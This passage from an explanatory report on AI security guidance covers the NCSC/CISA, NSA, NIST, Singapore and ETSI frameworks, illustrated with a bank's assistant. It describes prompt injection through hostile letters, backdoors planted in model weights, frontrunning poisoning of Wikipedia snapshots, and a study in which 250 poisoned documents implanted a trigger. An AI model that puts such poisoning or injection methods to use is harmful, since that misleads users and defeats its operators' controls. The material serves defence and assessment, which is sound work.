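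Threat modelling applies this general knowledge to one system. The team assesses what would happen to the system, its users, the organisation and society if the AI component were compromised or behaved unexpectedly, and documents its decisions. The bank's team might list the hostile letter as a threat and record its decision to block the assistant's access to correspondence. Sensitive data makes a system a more attractive target, so a store of loan files needs more care than a list of branch opening hours. A useful question from the 2022 principles is how staff would notice a jump in the error rate, given that they cannot rely on the model to report it.

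The third item, designing for security as well as performance, is the longest in the document. The team first confirms that AI suits the task. It then decides whether to train a model, adapt one or reach one through a supplier's programming interface, and it examines the supplier's own security. Several measures follow, each against a different danger:

- A downloaded model file can contain code that runs when someone opens it and gives an attacker control of the machine. The team scans the file and opens it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems.
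- Staff might send confidential data to an outside service. The team can require them to log in and confirm before anything sensitive leaves the organisation.
- Prompt injection does most harm when a system can act. If the assistant could change a customer's address, ordinary software outside the model should refuse any change that the customer had not confirmed.
- Detailed outputs help with evasion and model extraction, so the system should reveal no more than users need.

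The last design item is the choice of model, which affects how easily an attacker can mislead the system. The factors that NCSC and CISA list are the model's complexity, how well its developers can explain its outputs, the origin of its training data and the value of hardening it, for example by training it on examples of attacks. Complexity matters because, as the NCSC explained in 2022, a model too large for its data behaves unreliably on inputs that the data does not cover, which attackers can exploit. For its model that blocks suspicious payments, the bank might test a simple decision tree first and adopt a neural network only if the gain in accuracy justifies having outputs that are harder to explain.

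### Secure development

Data poisoning, backdoors and malicious software libraries can reach a system through its suppliers. NCSC and CISA want organisations to hold AI suppliers to the same standards as their other software suppliers, and to have an alternative ready for critical systems in case a supplier fails to meet those standards. For the bank, this means testing a second model before it has to switch.

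To guard against theft and tampering, the team tracks its assets, which include models, data, prompts, user feedback, logs and test reports. It controls who can change each one and keeps earlier versions so that it can restore a known good state after an attack. Logs and test reports are easy to overlook, but the bank's logs contain customers' questions, and a red team's report may describe unfixed weaknesses.

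Documentation shortens the investigation after an attack, though it does not stop the attack itself. The agencies ask for a record of the training data's sources, the system's intended scope and limits, cryptographic hashes, retention times and likely failures. They recommend model cards, which are short descriptions of a model in a standard form, and software bills of materials, which list every component in a product. When a flaw is reported in a widely used library, a team with such a list can quickly check whether its system contains that library.

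Technical debt is the future work and risk created by shortcuts that save time now. Suppose the bank's developers rush to meet a launch date and give the assistant one shared password for the whole document store, planning to replace it later. An attacker who obtains the password can read everything. The remedy is to record each shortcut, make someone responsible for removing it and set a date. NCSC and CISA expect AI projects to have a lot of technical debt because teams work quickly and have few established protocols.

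### Secure deployment

Conventional break-ins remain the simplest way to steal or damage a model. NCSC and CISA therefore want access controls on models, data and the pipelines that process them, in both research and live use. They also want sensitive code and data kept in separate environments. A poorly guarded research copy is dangerous even without customer data, because an attacker can learn the model's architecture from it and build a substitute to practise on before attacking the live system.

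A separate item covers attacks through the system's own interface, such as model extraction and model inversion. The team limits and monitors queries to detect attempts to extract confidential information. It also publishes hashes or digital signatures of the model files as soon as training ends, so that recipients can detect later tampering. For very sensitive data, the agencies mention differential privacy, which adds calculated random noise so that results reveal little about any one person, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. They acknowledge that such strong guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply.

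The item on incident management assumes that some attack will eventually succeed. The organisation writes plans for different scenarios, trains the people who will respond and keeps offline backups of critical resources. The bank could rehearse its response to the assistant quoting a stranger's letter, including who switches it off, who reads the logs and who calls the customer. NCSC and CISA also want providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. Otherwise the bank might have to pay its supplier for the logs it needs to investigate a failure by that supplier.

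Before release, the provider puts the system through "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as benchmarking and red teaming, and tells users about known limitations. The bank's testers would send hostile letters by the same route as real ones and delay the launch if the assistant followed their instructions. The guidelines do not cover tests of safety and fairness, so an organisation assessing trustworthiness as a whole needs another source for those.

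The final deployment item concerns mistakes and misuse by users. Ideally, the most secure setting is the only one, but if users need a choice, the default should resist common threats. For example, a supplier might ship its model with conversation storage switched off. The supplier should also tell users which parts of security they are responsible for, and whether its employees will read their data or train a model on it.

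### Secure operation and maintenance

After release, the provider measures the system's outputs to detect sudden and gradual changes. This can reveal tampering, poisoning through user feedback, and drift. The bank might ask its assistant the same few hundred questions every week and compare the answers. A sudden change could mean someone has altered the model or the instructions.

Monitoring inputs helps to catch evasion, extraction and prompt injection, as far as privacy law allows an organisation to keep the records. Some inputs exploit the way a system prepares its data, such as an image that looks harmless at full size but shows something else once the software has shrunk it. In its 2022 principles, the NCSC noted that many attackers send queries much faster than ordinary users, so an operator can slow them down and have a person review the logs. Checking query speed works poorly against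 indirect prompt injection, because a letter containing malicious instructions arrives once, at the same speed as any other letter.

NCSC and CISA want automatic updates by default, since attackers exploit known flaws in old versions. But an automatic update could leave the bank running a model it has never tested. The agencies therefore want suppliers to treat major updates as new versions, as ETSI later did, and to offer previews and a choice of version through the programming interface. The bank could then repeat its injection tests on the preview before switching.

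The last item is sharing lessons, which makes it harder to use one attack against many organisations. Providers should join information-sharing groups, let security researchers look for and report vulnerabilities, and publish bulletins when necessary. If the bank finds a phrase that defeats the supplier's filter, it tells the supplier, who can fix the filter and warn other customers.

### Using the guidelines for an assessment

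Most items describe a well-run organisation in the present tense: you monitor, you document, you are confident that AI suits the task. An assessor can turn each description into a question but must decide what counts as a pass. For the same item, one assessor might accept a security evaluation with fifty attempts at prompt injection, while another might demand five thousand and fail the system if more than one attempt succeeded. A few items are easier to check, such as whether a supplier published hashes of its model or charges for its audit logs.

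NCSC and CISA explain that attackers differ in skill and method, so not every guideline applies directly to every organisation, and each organisation should read the document alongside its own uses and threats. This is a good reason not to set one pass mark for everybody, since a tool that sorts holiday photographs does not need to withstand the same attacks as the bank's assistant. It is a weaker reason for not specifying what evidence providers should produce, because the agencies could still have asked every provider for a detailed test report.

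Lawyer Stuart Davey, in Pinsent Masons' *Experts back new global guidelines for AI security*, welcomed the attention to security throughout the lifecycle. Yet the guidelines have no retirement stage and mention decommissioning only in a parenthesis under technical debt. The omission is odd because the NCSC's 2022 guidance had a separate part on the end of a system's life. Besides secure disposal, that part advised organisations to consider how long they might have to defend decisions made with the system's help. If the bank's model had contributed to refusing a loan, the bank would need to know whether the logs would be enough to explain the refusal or whether it must also keep the weights or the training data, a question that a team using only the 2023 guidelines would probably not consider.

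Critics at the time focused on the fact that the guidance was voluntary. In Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules*, Chris Hughes, an adviser at the security company Endor Labs and a fellow at CISA, argued that companies under pressure to sell quickly tend not to do what nobody requires. He said the document uses the word "should" 51 times. It uses the word fewer than twenty times, but his argument about incentives does not depend on the count. Hughes also conceded that regulation can be cumbersome and shut out younger companies.

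Opinions differed on whether the advice was practical. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher quoted in TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, liked the focus but found the document "pretty vague" about what to do. In NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2023), Chris Anley, the security firm's chief scientist, praised it for defining specific actions and said its examples matched problems his firm was finding in real systems, including data poisoning and leaks of training data. The text supports both views. It recommends opening a downloaded model in a sandbox, which is specific, but its advice to apply "appropriate restrictions" to what a system can do leaves readers with the hard decision of which restrictions are appropriate.

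The guidelines' usefulness also depended on the reader's starting point. Hughes thought they offered little to organisations that already had decent security. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called them "the barest of outlines", but good enough for a company to build its own security manual on. The bank could use them this way, adding its own tests and limits to each item.

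Voluntary guidelines could be published quickly because, as Paul Brucciani of the security company WithSecure pointed out in Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security*, they need no legislation. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it was still not law when the agencies published their guidelines. NCSC and CISA promised to review the text regularly, but the copy on the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) website is marked as last updated on the day of publication. The agencies added detail in separate guidance on individual stages. Requirements that an assessor could test came later, in the ETSI standard that grew out of this work.

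## Guidance for deployment, data and software supply, 2024 to 2025

The November 2023 guidelines covered the whole lifecycle of an AI system in 20 pages. Over the next two years, many of the same agencies wrote longer guidance on parts of it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which starts when an organisation has acquired a model. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) covers the work before release. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) cover the whole lifecycle. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the joint data guidance that ASD's ACSC also published. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*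 (2025) covers AI in systems that run physical equipment, such as those at dams and water treatment works.

| Guidance | Date | Main readers | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, on deployment | April 2024 | Organisations that run models built by others | Deployment; operation and maintenance |
| Booth and colleagues | July 2024 | Makers of generative models, makers of systems that use them, and buyers | Development, from data sourcing to building the model into other software |
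| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | October 2024 | System owners | Planning and design to end of life |
| NSA, on data | May 2025 | Organisations that use AI daily, especially federal agencies, defence contractors and critical infrastructure | All six stages from planning to monitoring |
| CISA, on industrial control | December 2025 | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Design to operation and maintenance |

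### Running a model that someone else built

The deployment guidance is intended for defence contractors and owners of national security systems, according to an NSA press release (2024). The bank with the customer assistant can also use the guidance if it runs the model on its own servers or in a private cloud. If the model stays with the supplier and the bank only sends it questions, the guidance does not apply to the bank, but the bank should ask whether the supplier follows it.

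The buyer's first step is to require a threat model from the system's main developer and use it to plan defences. A bank, for example, might find that the developer considered hostile questions from users but not letters in a document store that contain malicious text. Under the 2023 guidelines, suppliers should explain the risks they cannot remove. A threat model gives the buyer more information, because it also shows which risks the supplier has not considered.

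Like the 2023 guidelines, the NSA's guidance advises staff to scan an imported model in isolation before running it on the organisation's main network. Backdoors in the weights are much harder to find than malicious code in the file. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers scan for backdoors, but acknowledge that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly.

Each new version of the model needs a full evaluation of its accuracy, performance and security before it goes live. The operator also needs a quick way to block suspicious users, cut all incoming connections and return to the last known good version. If an update makes the assistant start inventing fees, the bank can restore the previous version within minutes. Restoring an older version helps less against prompt injection, since that version is probably vulnerable too.

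Singapore's guidelines have five stages: planning and design, development, deployment, operations and maintenance, and end of life, when the owner has to dispose of the data and the model properly. The 2023 guidelines had no end-of-life stage. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore asks owners to assess the risks, decide which to treat first, choose measures and then judge the risk that remains. The companion guide gives practical measures for each stage. The agency's main concerns are attacks on the model itself and on its supply chain.

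### When a mistake can damage equipment

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. A wrong answer from AI there can injure people, so CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries set stricter limits on its use than the earlier guidance did. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

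The agencies' main technical measure is to have the plant's network send sensor readings out to the AI system without giving that system standing access back into the network. An attacker who takes over the AI can then falsify its advice but cannot use it to reach the pumps. The advice goes to an engineer, who approves or rejects it through the plant's usual procedure for changes. Operators also set limits at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. This fallback works only if staff can still run the equipment by hand, so the agencies recommend training them to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses.

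Equipment makers increasingly build AI into their products, sometimes with a permanent internet connection. CISA advises buyers to demand a software bill of materials, details of where the model runs and the ability to turn off AI features. Vendors should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

The agencies illustrate the decision to buy with a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner sets its targets in advance: 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and no more than 80 per cent of the network's capacity for collecting data. These targets are much easier to check than the "appropriate" measures in the 2023 guidelines. The example is less precise about false alarms, which should only be "rare".

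A numerical limit on false alarms matters because failures are uncommon. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generators will fail next month, and the system detects nine of them but also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the healthy ones. Engineers would receive about 59 alarms, of which nine would be correct. They might soon start ignoring the alarms, as the inspectors in Copenhagen suspected some dispatchers had. The agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real faults, and the owner of the generators could use that comparison to set a limit.

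### Separate environments and access to the weights

Booth and colleagues extend a NIST framework for writing secure software. They add tasks for AI and give each task in the framework a high, medium or low priority. Like the NCSC with its 2022 principles, they say each organisation should choose tasks according to its risks and costs rather than treat the result as a checklist.

One high-priority task is to separate the environments for developing, training, testing and distributing a model. For its payment-blocking model, the bank might let data scientists experiment on invented records in one environment, train the model on real payments in a second and run it in a third. Someone who steals a data scientist's password then reaches only the invented records. The team should also monitor training and log every change to a stored model.

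Reward models need separate storage. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and that model learns to produce answers that score well. An attacker who altered the scores could teach it bad behaviour without directly changing the training text or the weights.

A model's weights deserve the tightest control because they contain the result of costly computing, data collection and research, as NSA explains. Booth and colleagues want developers to store the weights apart from the training data and allow only indirect access, with people sending inputs to the model through software and never handling the file. They suggest considering a ban on all human access. NSA recommends that any access to the weights require two authorised people acting together, so that no dishonest or careless employee can copy them alone.

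Encrypting the stored weights adds another barrier. The operator keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, so a thief who copies the file cannot read it. None of these barriers prevents model extraction, so the operator still needs to limit queries and outputs.

### How a hash check catches an altered file

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its code.

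Suppose the bank downloads its language model and runs it on its own servers:

1. The supplier computes the hash of the finished model file and publishes it. The code begins with 7c1e.
2. The bank downloads the file and computes the hash itself. All 64 characters match, so the bank has an exact copy.
3. The bank stores the code in a secure vault, away from the file.
4. Three weeks later, a dishonest contractor changes some of the weights so that the assistant sends customers to a fraudulent website whenever a question contains a certain phrase. The file keeps its name, size and date.
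5. At the next restart, the bank's software computes the hash again. The code now begins with e05b, so the software refuses to load the file and alerts the security team.

The team restores an archived copy and finds out who had access to the server. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed this backdoor.

The bank caught the change because it repeated the check after the day of the download. It had also stored the hash separately from the model. If both had been in the same folder, the contractor could have replaced both. The NSA therefore recommends keeping hashes in a vault or hardware security module, and archiving a copy of each release where nobody can tamper with it.

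Booth and colleagues give high priority to buyers verifying the models they acquire, but only medium priority to suppliers providing a hash or signature. Without either, a buyer has nothing to compare its copy with, so the bank should require one of them in its contract.

### Signatures and provenance records

A hash alone does not identify who released a file. If an intruder takes over the supplier's download page and replaces both the model and the published hash, the bank will still find that the hashes match. To guard against this, the supplier can use a secret key to create a digital signature from the hash, which anyone can verify with the supplier's public key. The intruder cannot produce a valid signature without also stealing the secret key.

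NSA wants the original version of a dataset to be digitally signed, and each revision to be signed by the person who made it. It recommends signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, which may one day forge the signatures commonly used today.

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, when it was collected, and who has changed it since. The NSA recommends a signed ledger where people can add entries but not edit existing ones. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that rewriting an old entry breaks its link to the next. If a developer permanently crops an image, the cropped version goes in as a new entry. The team verifies the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the data.

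If a bad source is discovered later, the developer can trace it to every dataset and model that used it. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the origin of data is not always known, and they ask developers to list any such data. A buyer can then at least see how much of the training set is untraceable.

NSA also suggests that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. This is a weak assurance, because a supplier that never searched its data would know of no compromised data and could sign truthfully. In the same guidance, NSA says suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide test results, and the bank would learn more from those.

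### Data poisoned before anyone computes a hash

Now suppose the attacker plants a backdoor without touching the bank's server. Months before the supplier trains its model, the attacker publishes web pages that pair a certain phrase with the address of the fraudulent website. A company that compiles training data copies the pages, computes a hash for each and signs the dataset. The supplier downloads it, and every hash matches. After training, the supplier computes the hash of a model that already contains the backdoor. When the bank checks the file, all 64 characters match, so it loads the model.

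Every check in this chain works correctly, because nobody changed anything after the first hash. The signature correctly identifies a curator who was deceived.

The NSA describes a version of this attack called frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month at known times. An attacker can change an article just before the snapshot. The change stays in the snapshot even if volunteers undo it an hour later. The NSA suggests randomising the order in which the snapshot captures the articles, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to examine them. Both measures depend on reviewers recognising a malicious edit, and some edits look harmless to people but still affect a model.

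Data scraped from the open web is harder to defend because it has no curator and no trusted original version. NSA proposes checking whether sources agree. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them. NSA advises organisations that cannot examine such data properly not to use it for now.

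### How little poisoned data is enough

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues searched the address lists of ten popular datasets for expired domains and worked out what the domains would cost. The $60 price for COYO-700M in the agencies' data guidance comes from this study, and would have bought control of about 0.01 per cent of the dataset. The researchers also estimated that frontrunning could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia.

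Poisoning even 0.01 per cent of the training data may be enough to plant a backdoor. In an earlier experiment, Carlini and Andreas Terzis planted one in a model that links images to text by altering 300 of 3 million training images. The 2023 study measured access to data and did not train a model on poisoned web pages, so it left open how much poisoned data it would take to compromise a large language model.

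Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested data poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words, to train the model to produce nonsense whenever the phrase appeared.

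The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Many people had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

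The result undermines the common defence of adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples. NSA had advised developers to do this five months earlier, and ENISA's 2023 framework contained similar advice. In these experiments, outnumbering the poisoned samples by a much larger margin gave little protection.

Spot checks are hardly better. If 250 documents in a dataset of 250 million are poisoned, a team that reads 10,000 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. Developers have to screen every document automatically, trace suspicious ones to their source and test the trained model for unexpected behaviour. Screening might well have caught the random words in the experiment, but fluent text that recommends a fraudulent website would be harder to spot. NSA calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" for which nobody can yet prescribe exact methods.

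The models in the study learned to produce nonsense, a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial models. The researchers did not establish whether a few hundred documents could teach a commercial model of that size something more complex, such as writing insecure software. An attacker also still has to get the documents past the developer's filters. But a buyer can no longer treat a large training set as protection, and the bank, which cannot inspect the set anyway, has another reason to restrict what its assistant can read and do.

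### ETSI's 18 data quality metrics

A more general way to check data is to score its quality. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics with formulas. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) sorts them into four groups: the basics, such as completeness and accuracy; usability, such as being up to date and traceable to a source; fairness; and privacy.

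Most of the formulas are simple. Completeness is the number of values present divided by the number expected. In ETSI's example, five records from a pump should hold five values each, and three values are missing, so the score is 22 out of 25, or 88 per cent.

ETSI tried ten of the metrics on readings from aircraft engines and eight on records from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to predict income. These are some of the results:

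| Dataset | Metric | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Accuracy | 100% | All 192 readings from one sensor fell within the expected range |
| Engines | Traceability | 75% | The documentation met three of four requirements; some units were unclear |
| Census | Completeness | 99.1% | 4,262 of 455,854 values were missing |
| Census | Anonymity | Smallest group: 1 person | Age, race, sex and country together can single somebody out |
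| Census | Representation bias | 0.36 | 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men had the high-income label |
| Census | Confidentiality | 0% | Nothing was masked or encrypted |

The engine data scored well, but it came from a NASA simulation, so we can learn little from it about sensors in a real factory. The accuracy test was also lenient because ETSI derived the acceptable range partly from the average and spread of the same readings. A sensor that always read one degree too high would have passed. The traceability score did reflect a real weakness, since ETSI gives the expected temperatures in degrees Celsius in one place and in degrees Rankine in another. The same number in Rankine is a much lower temperature.

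The bias score is the share of women with high incomes divided by the share of men with high incomes. A low score may reflect real differences in pay in 1994 rather than errors in the data, and a model trained on accurate records could still learn to treat women unfairly. Despite its name, the score does not measure how well the dataset represents women, who account for only about a third of the records.

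The most important limitation for security is in the integrity metric. ETSI defines integrity as including freedom from unauthorised changes, but calculates it as the average of completeness, accuracy and consistency. The formula contains no hash or signature check, so the score could stay at 100 per cent if an attacker replaced one plausible value with another. Poisoned documents could also score 100 per cent if every field were filled in correctly.

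The metrics are more useful against ordinary faults. The bank could use them to find duplicate documents, out-of-date fee tables and files with no recorded source. Markovic reports that the group behind the metrics has built an open-source tool to calculate the scores. Some scores need outside information, such as tax records to check the accuracy of the incomes in the census data. ETSI published the metrics as a technical report, which imposes no requirements, and recommends developing them into a formal specification with standard test methods.

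## From advice to testable requirements, 2025 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2025 the cybersecurity agencies described good practice in growing detail, but they left each assessor to decide what to accept as proof. In January 2025 the UK government published a code of numbered requirements, and by December ETSI had turned it into a European Standard. The United States chose instead to add AI to the general cybersecurity documents that its agencies and many companies already use.

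### From a British code to a European standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted the public on its plan from 15 May to 9 August 2024. Of those who replied, 80 per cent endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. The UK government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary and supplements a separate code for software in general, so an organisation that follows the AI code still has to secure its ordinary computers and programs. The AI code does not cover academics who build systems only for research, and it probably does not cover companies that sell models without developing or deploying them.

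The government always meant the code to become an international standard and submitted it to ETSI, which published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. A specification already contains requirements, but a European Standard needs wider approval, so the text went through ETSI's approval procedure from September to December 2025. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the procedure involved gathering comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries. ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025.

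The requirements hardly changed between the British code and the ETSI standard. Both have the same 13 principles in the same order, and most provisions match word for word. ETSI widened the definition of a system operator to include whoever maintains a system, and noted how the standard's roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act. A company that had prepared for the British code in February 2025 would have had little to redo by the end of the year.

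European Standard status mainly affects the national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia put the ETSI text into force on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published it a week later. Companies remain free to ignore the standard. Some European documents, called harmonised standards, give a presumption of conformity with a law once the EU lists them in its Official Journal (Mueck, 2026, *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*). Estonia's catalogue does not link EN 304 223 to any directive or regulation, so following it brings no such presumption there.

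### What "shall" and "should" demand

The standard has 72 provisions. Of these, 49 contain requirements, marked "shall", that an organisation must meet to claim conformity. The other 23 contain only recommendations, marked "should", which an organisation could ignore and still conform. The standard is voluntary, so its requirements bind only organisations that choose to claim conformity or whose customers write the standard into a contract.

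Some provisions contain both "shall" and "should", and the table counts these under "shall". For example, an organisation that works with an outside provider "shall" investigate the provider first, but only "should" ensure that it follows the standard. The bank could therefore conform while buying its model from a company that does not follow the standard, as long as it had investigated the company first.

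| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Make staff aware of AI threats | Developers, operators, data custodians | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
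| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
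| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | Operators, judging by the wording; ETSI names no main party | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 |

### The principles, phase by phase

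In the design phase, organisations must first tailor AI security training to each person's job. The bank's call centre staff might learn to recognise a manipulated answer, while its programmers learn secure coding. Under the second principle, developers keep an audit trail of the system's models, datasets and prompts, and data custodians check that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the data.

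The third principle makes part of the 2023 advice a duty. Developers must warn operators about threats they cannot remove, and operators must warn end-users. But operators choose countermeasures partly by cost and their own risk tolerance, so two banks could receive the same warning and protect their customers very differently.

Human oversight is mostly a recommendation under the fourth principle, but it becomes a duty when an organisation counts it among its safeguards. If the bank tells an assessor that employees review doubtful answers before customers see them, the bank has to build and check technical measures that make the review work, such as showing the employee the source passages for each answer.

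In the development phase, all three parties keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. Operators adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. Developers and operators publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, so that a researcher who finds a way to manipulate the assistant knows whom to contact. Developers also keep development separate from live use, and non-public training data is allowed only in the training and development environments.

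The seventh principle has no recommendations. An operator may use a poorly documented model, but it has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add protective measures and share the document with end-users in an accessible form. The bank's customers count as end-users, so if its supplier says little about how it built the model, the bank would have to explain to them why it bought the model anyway. This gives the bank a strong reason to ask for better documents before signing.

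The eighth principle, documentation, is the only one that ETSI assigns mainly to developers. Besides recording the hashes and data sources described earlier, ETSI recommends logging every change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each question. Changing one line of the prompt can affect the assistant's behaviour as much as replacing the model can. Under the ninth principle, developers test everything they release, and operators test it again, with the developers' help, before deployment.

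The only principle for deployment is about communication. Under it, operators tell end-users how the system handles their data, what it is for and how it may fail. ETSI also recommends that developers and operators help users during and after a security incident, on terms agreed in advance.

Maintenance covers patches and monitoring. Developers supply security updates where possible and plan for cases where they cannot, such as a weakness that only retraining would remove. Both end-of-life provisions, which cover the secure disposal described earlier, are mandatory.

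### Where the requirements fall

Design and development contain 57 of the 72 provisions. Early decisions are easier to change, which is also why Newman's taxonomy and capAI emphasize them so heavily. However, the count exaggerates the imbalance because the phase labels are partly convention. The 2023 guidelines put infrastructure security under deployment, while ETSI puts it under development. Moving those six provisions to deployment would raise its count from five to 11 and cut development's from 31 to 25, but the required work would stay the same.

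Other provisions are listed under phases where a reader might not look for them. The duty to warn end-users before updating a model is listed under the development phase, though the bank would carry it out while the assistant was running. A recommendation to monitor the infrastructure continuously is listed under design. The UK government acknowledged in its code that international frameworks define the AI lifecycle differently, and presented its five phases as a help to readers. An assessor of a system already in use should therefore check all 13 principles, including the nine under design and development.

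The imbalance between "shall" and "should" is a more serious problem because it changes what an organisation has to do. After release, operators must log system and user actions, but analysing the logs and tracking changes in the system's performance are only recommended. The bank could store every conversation for a year, never open the files, and still meet the logging requirement. Investigators could use the records after a customer complained, but the bank would not learn of poisoning or drift from them in the meantime.

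An assessor can still insist on monitoring indirectly, because ETSI requires operators to apply controls to the risks that their own analysis identifies. If the bank's threat model lists gradual poisoning through customer feedback, the assessor can ask which control addresses it, and a log that nobody reads is a weak control. This works only if the bank included the risk in its threat model, so a careless analysis leaves the bank with fewer duties.

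Testing has a similar gap. Developers and operators must both test, but using independent testers is only recommended. This lets a three-person company conform without hiring specialists, which is reasonable for a baseline meant for everyone. For a bank, whose own staff may be under pressure to meet a launch date, independent testing is worth paying for. Likewise, a recovery plan for attacks on AI is mandatory, but the ability to restore a known good state is only recommended.

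Even the mandatory provisions vary in how testable they are. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a vulnerability policy, but deciding whether confidential weights have "proportionate protections" takes judgement. The requirement to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is the hardest to test. No assistant built on a language model could meet it literally, because nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, and ETSI warns elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even with every control in place. Someone therefore has to choose a set of tests, and an assessor has to read "withstand" as passing them.

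### Assessing the bank's assistant

The ETSI standard does not specify what evidence to collect or what counts as a pass. For the bank's assistant, a careful assessor might take one mandatory provision from each phase and proceed as follows.

| Phase and provision | Evidence to request | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, 5.1.2-6: grant only the permissions the system needs, and assess their risks | A list of permissions with reasons and risk assessments; an attempt to open a customer's letter through the assistant's account | The account opens only the published product terms | The account opens letters that none of the assistant's tasks requires |
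| Development, 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations on a released model | The bank's dated test report, with the model version and the results | The bank tested the version it intends to run | The bank filed the supplier's report and ran nothing |
| Deployment, 5.3.1-1: tell end-users how the system uses, accesses and stores their data | The notice beside the chat window, the supplier's contract and the route of one test conversation | The notice agrees with the contract and the route | The supplier's employees may read conversations and the notice omits this |
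| Maintenance, 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | The entries for a question that the assessor asked an hour earlier | The entries show the question, the passages retrieved and the answer | The log contains only the answers |
| End of life, 5.5.1-2: involve data custodians and securely delete data and settings | The custodian's sign-off, the deletion record and an attempt to restore old conversations from a backup | The custodian approved the list and no deleted conversation is readable | A forgotten backup still contains readable conversations |

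The permission check is the clearest because the assessor can test directly whether access is blocked, but it still leaves room for argument. Suppose the bank says the assistant needs access to letters to tell customers whether a complaint has arrived. The provision allows whatever access the function requires, so the assessor would then check whether the assistant can open only the letters of the customer who is asking, and whether a record of arrival dates would be enough.

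An assessor can easily establish that the bank ran the evaluations but has no agreed way to judge the results. If the bank sends 50 hostile letters and the assistant obeys ten, the bank has still satisfied this provision, because it re-ran its evaluations. The assessor has to count the failure under the duty to manage identified risks. An assessor who marks each provision separately could miss the connection and pass the bank on both.

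The data notice is a test of honesty more than of technology. A bank's lawyers can write an accurate notice in a day if the supplier has told them where conversations go, and ETSI obliges an outside developer to pass this information on. When the notice doesn't match the supplier's terms, the supplier has often changed them after the bank wrote the notice, so the assessor should compare the dates of the two documents.

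An assessor can test logging better by asking the assistant a new question and checking what was logged than by reading a sample selected by the bank. The retrieved passages are the part of the log most easily left out. Without them, an investigator could see that the assistant had quoted a stranger's letter but not which document had contained the hostile instruction.

The end-of-life provision applies only once the bank decides to shut something down, and ETSI does not require a shutdown plan in advance. In the assistant's first year there is therefore nothing to test, unless the bank has replaced an earlier version that the assessor could examine. The custodian matters because the law may require the bank to keep some records, and someone has to separate those from the ones it should destroy.

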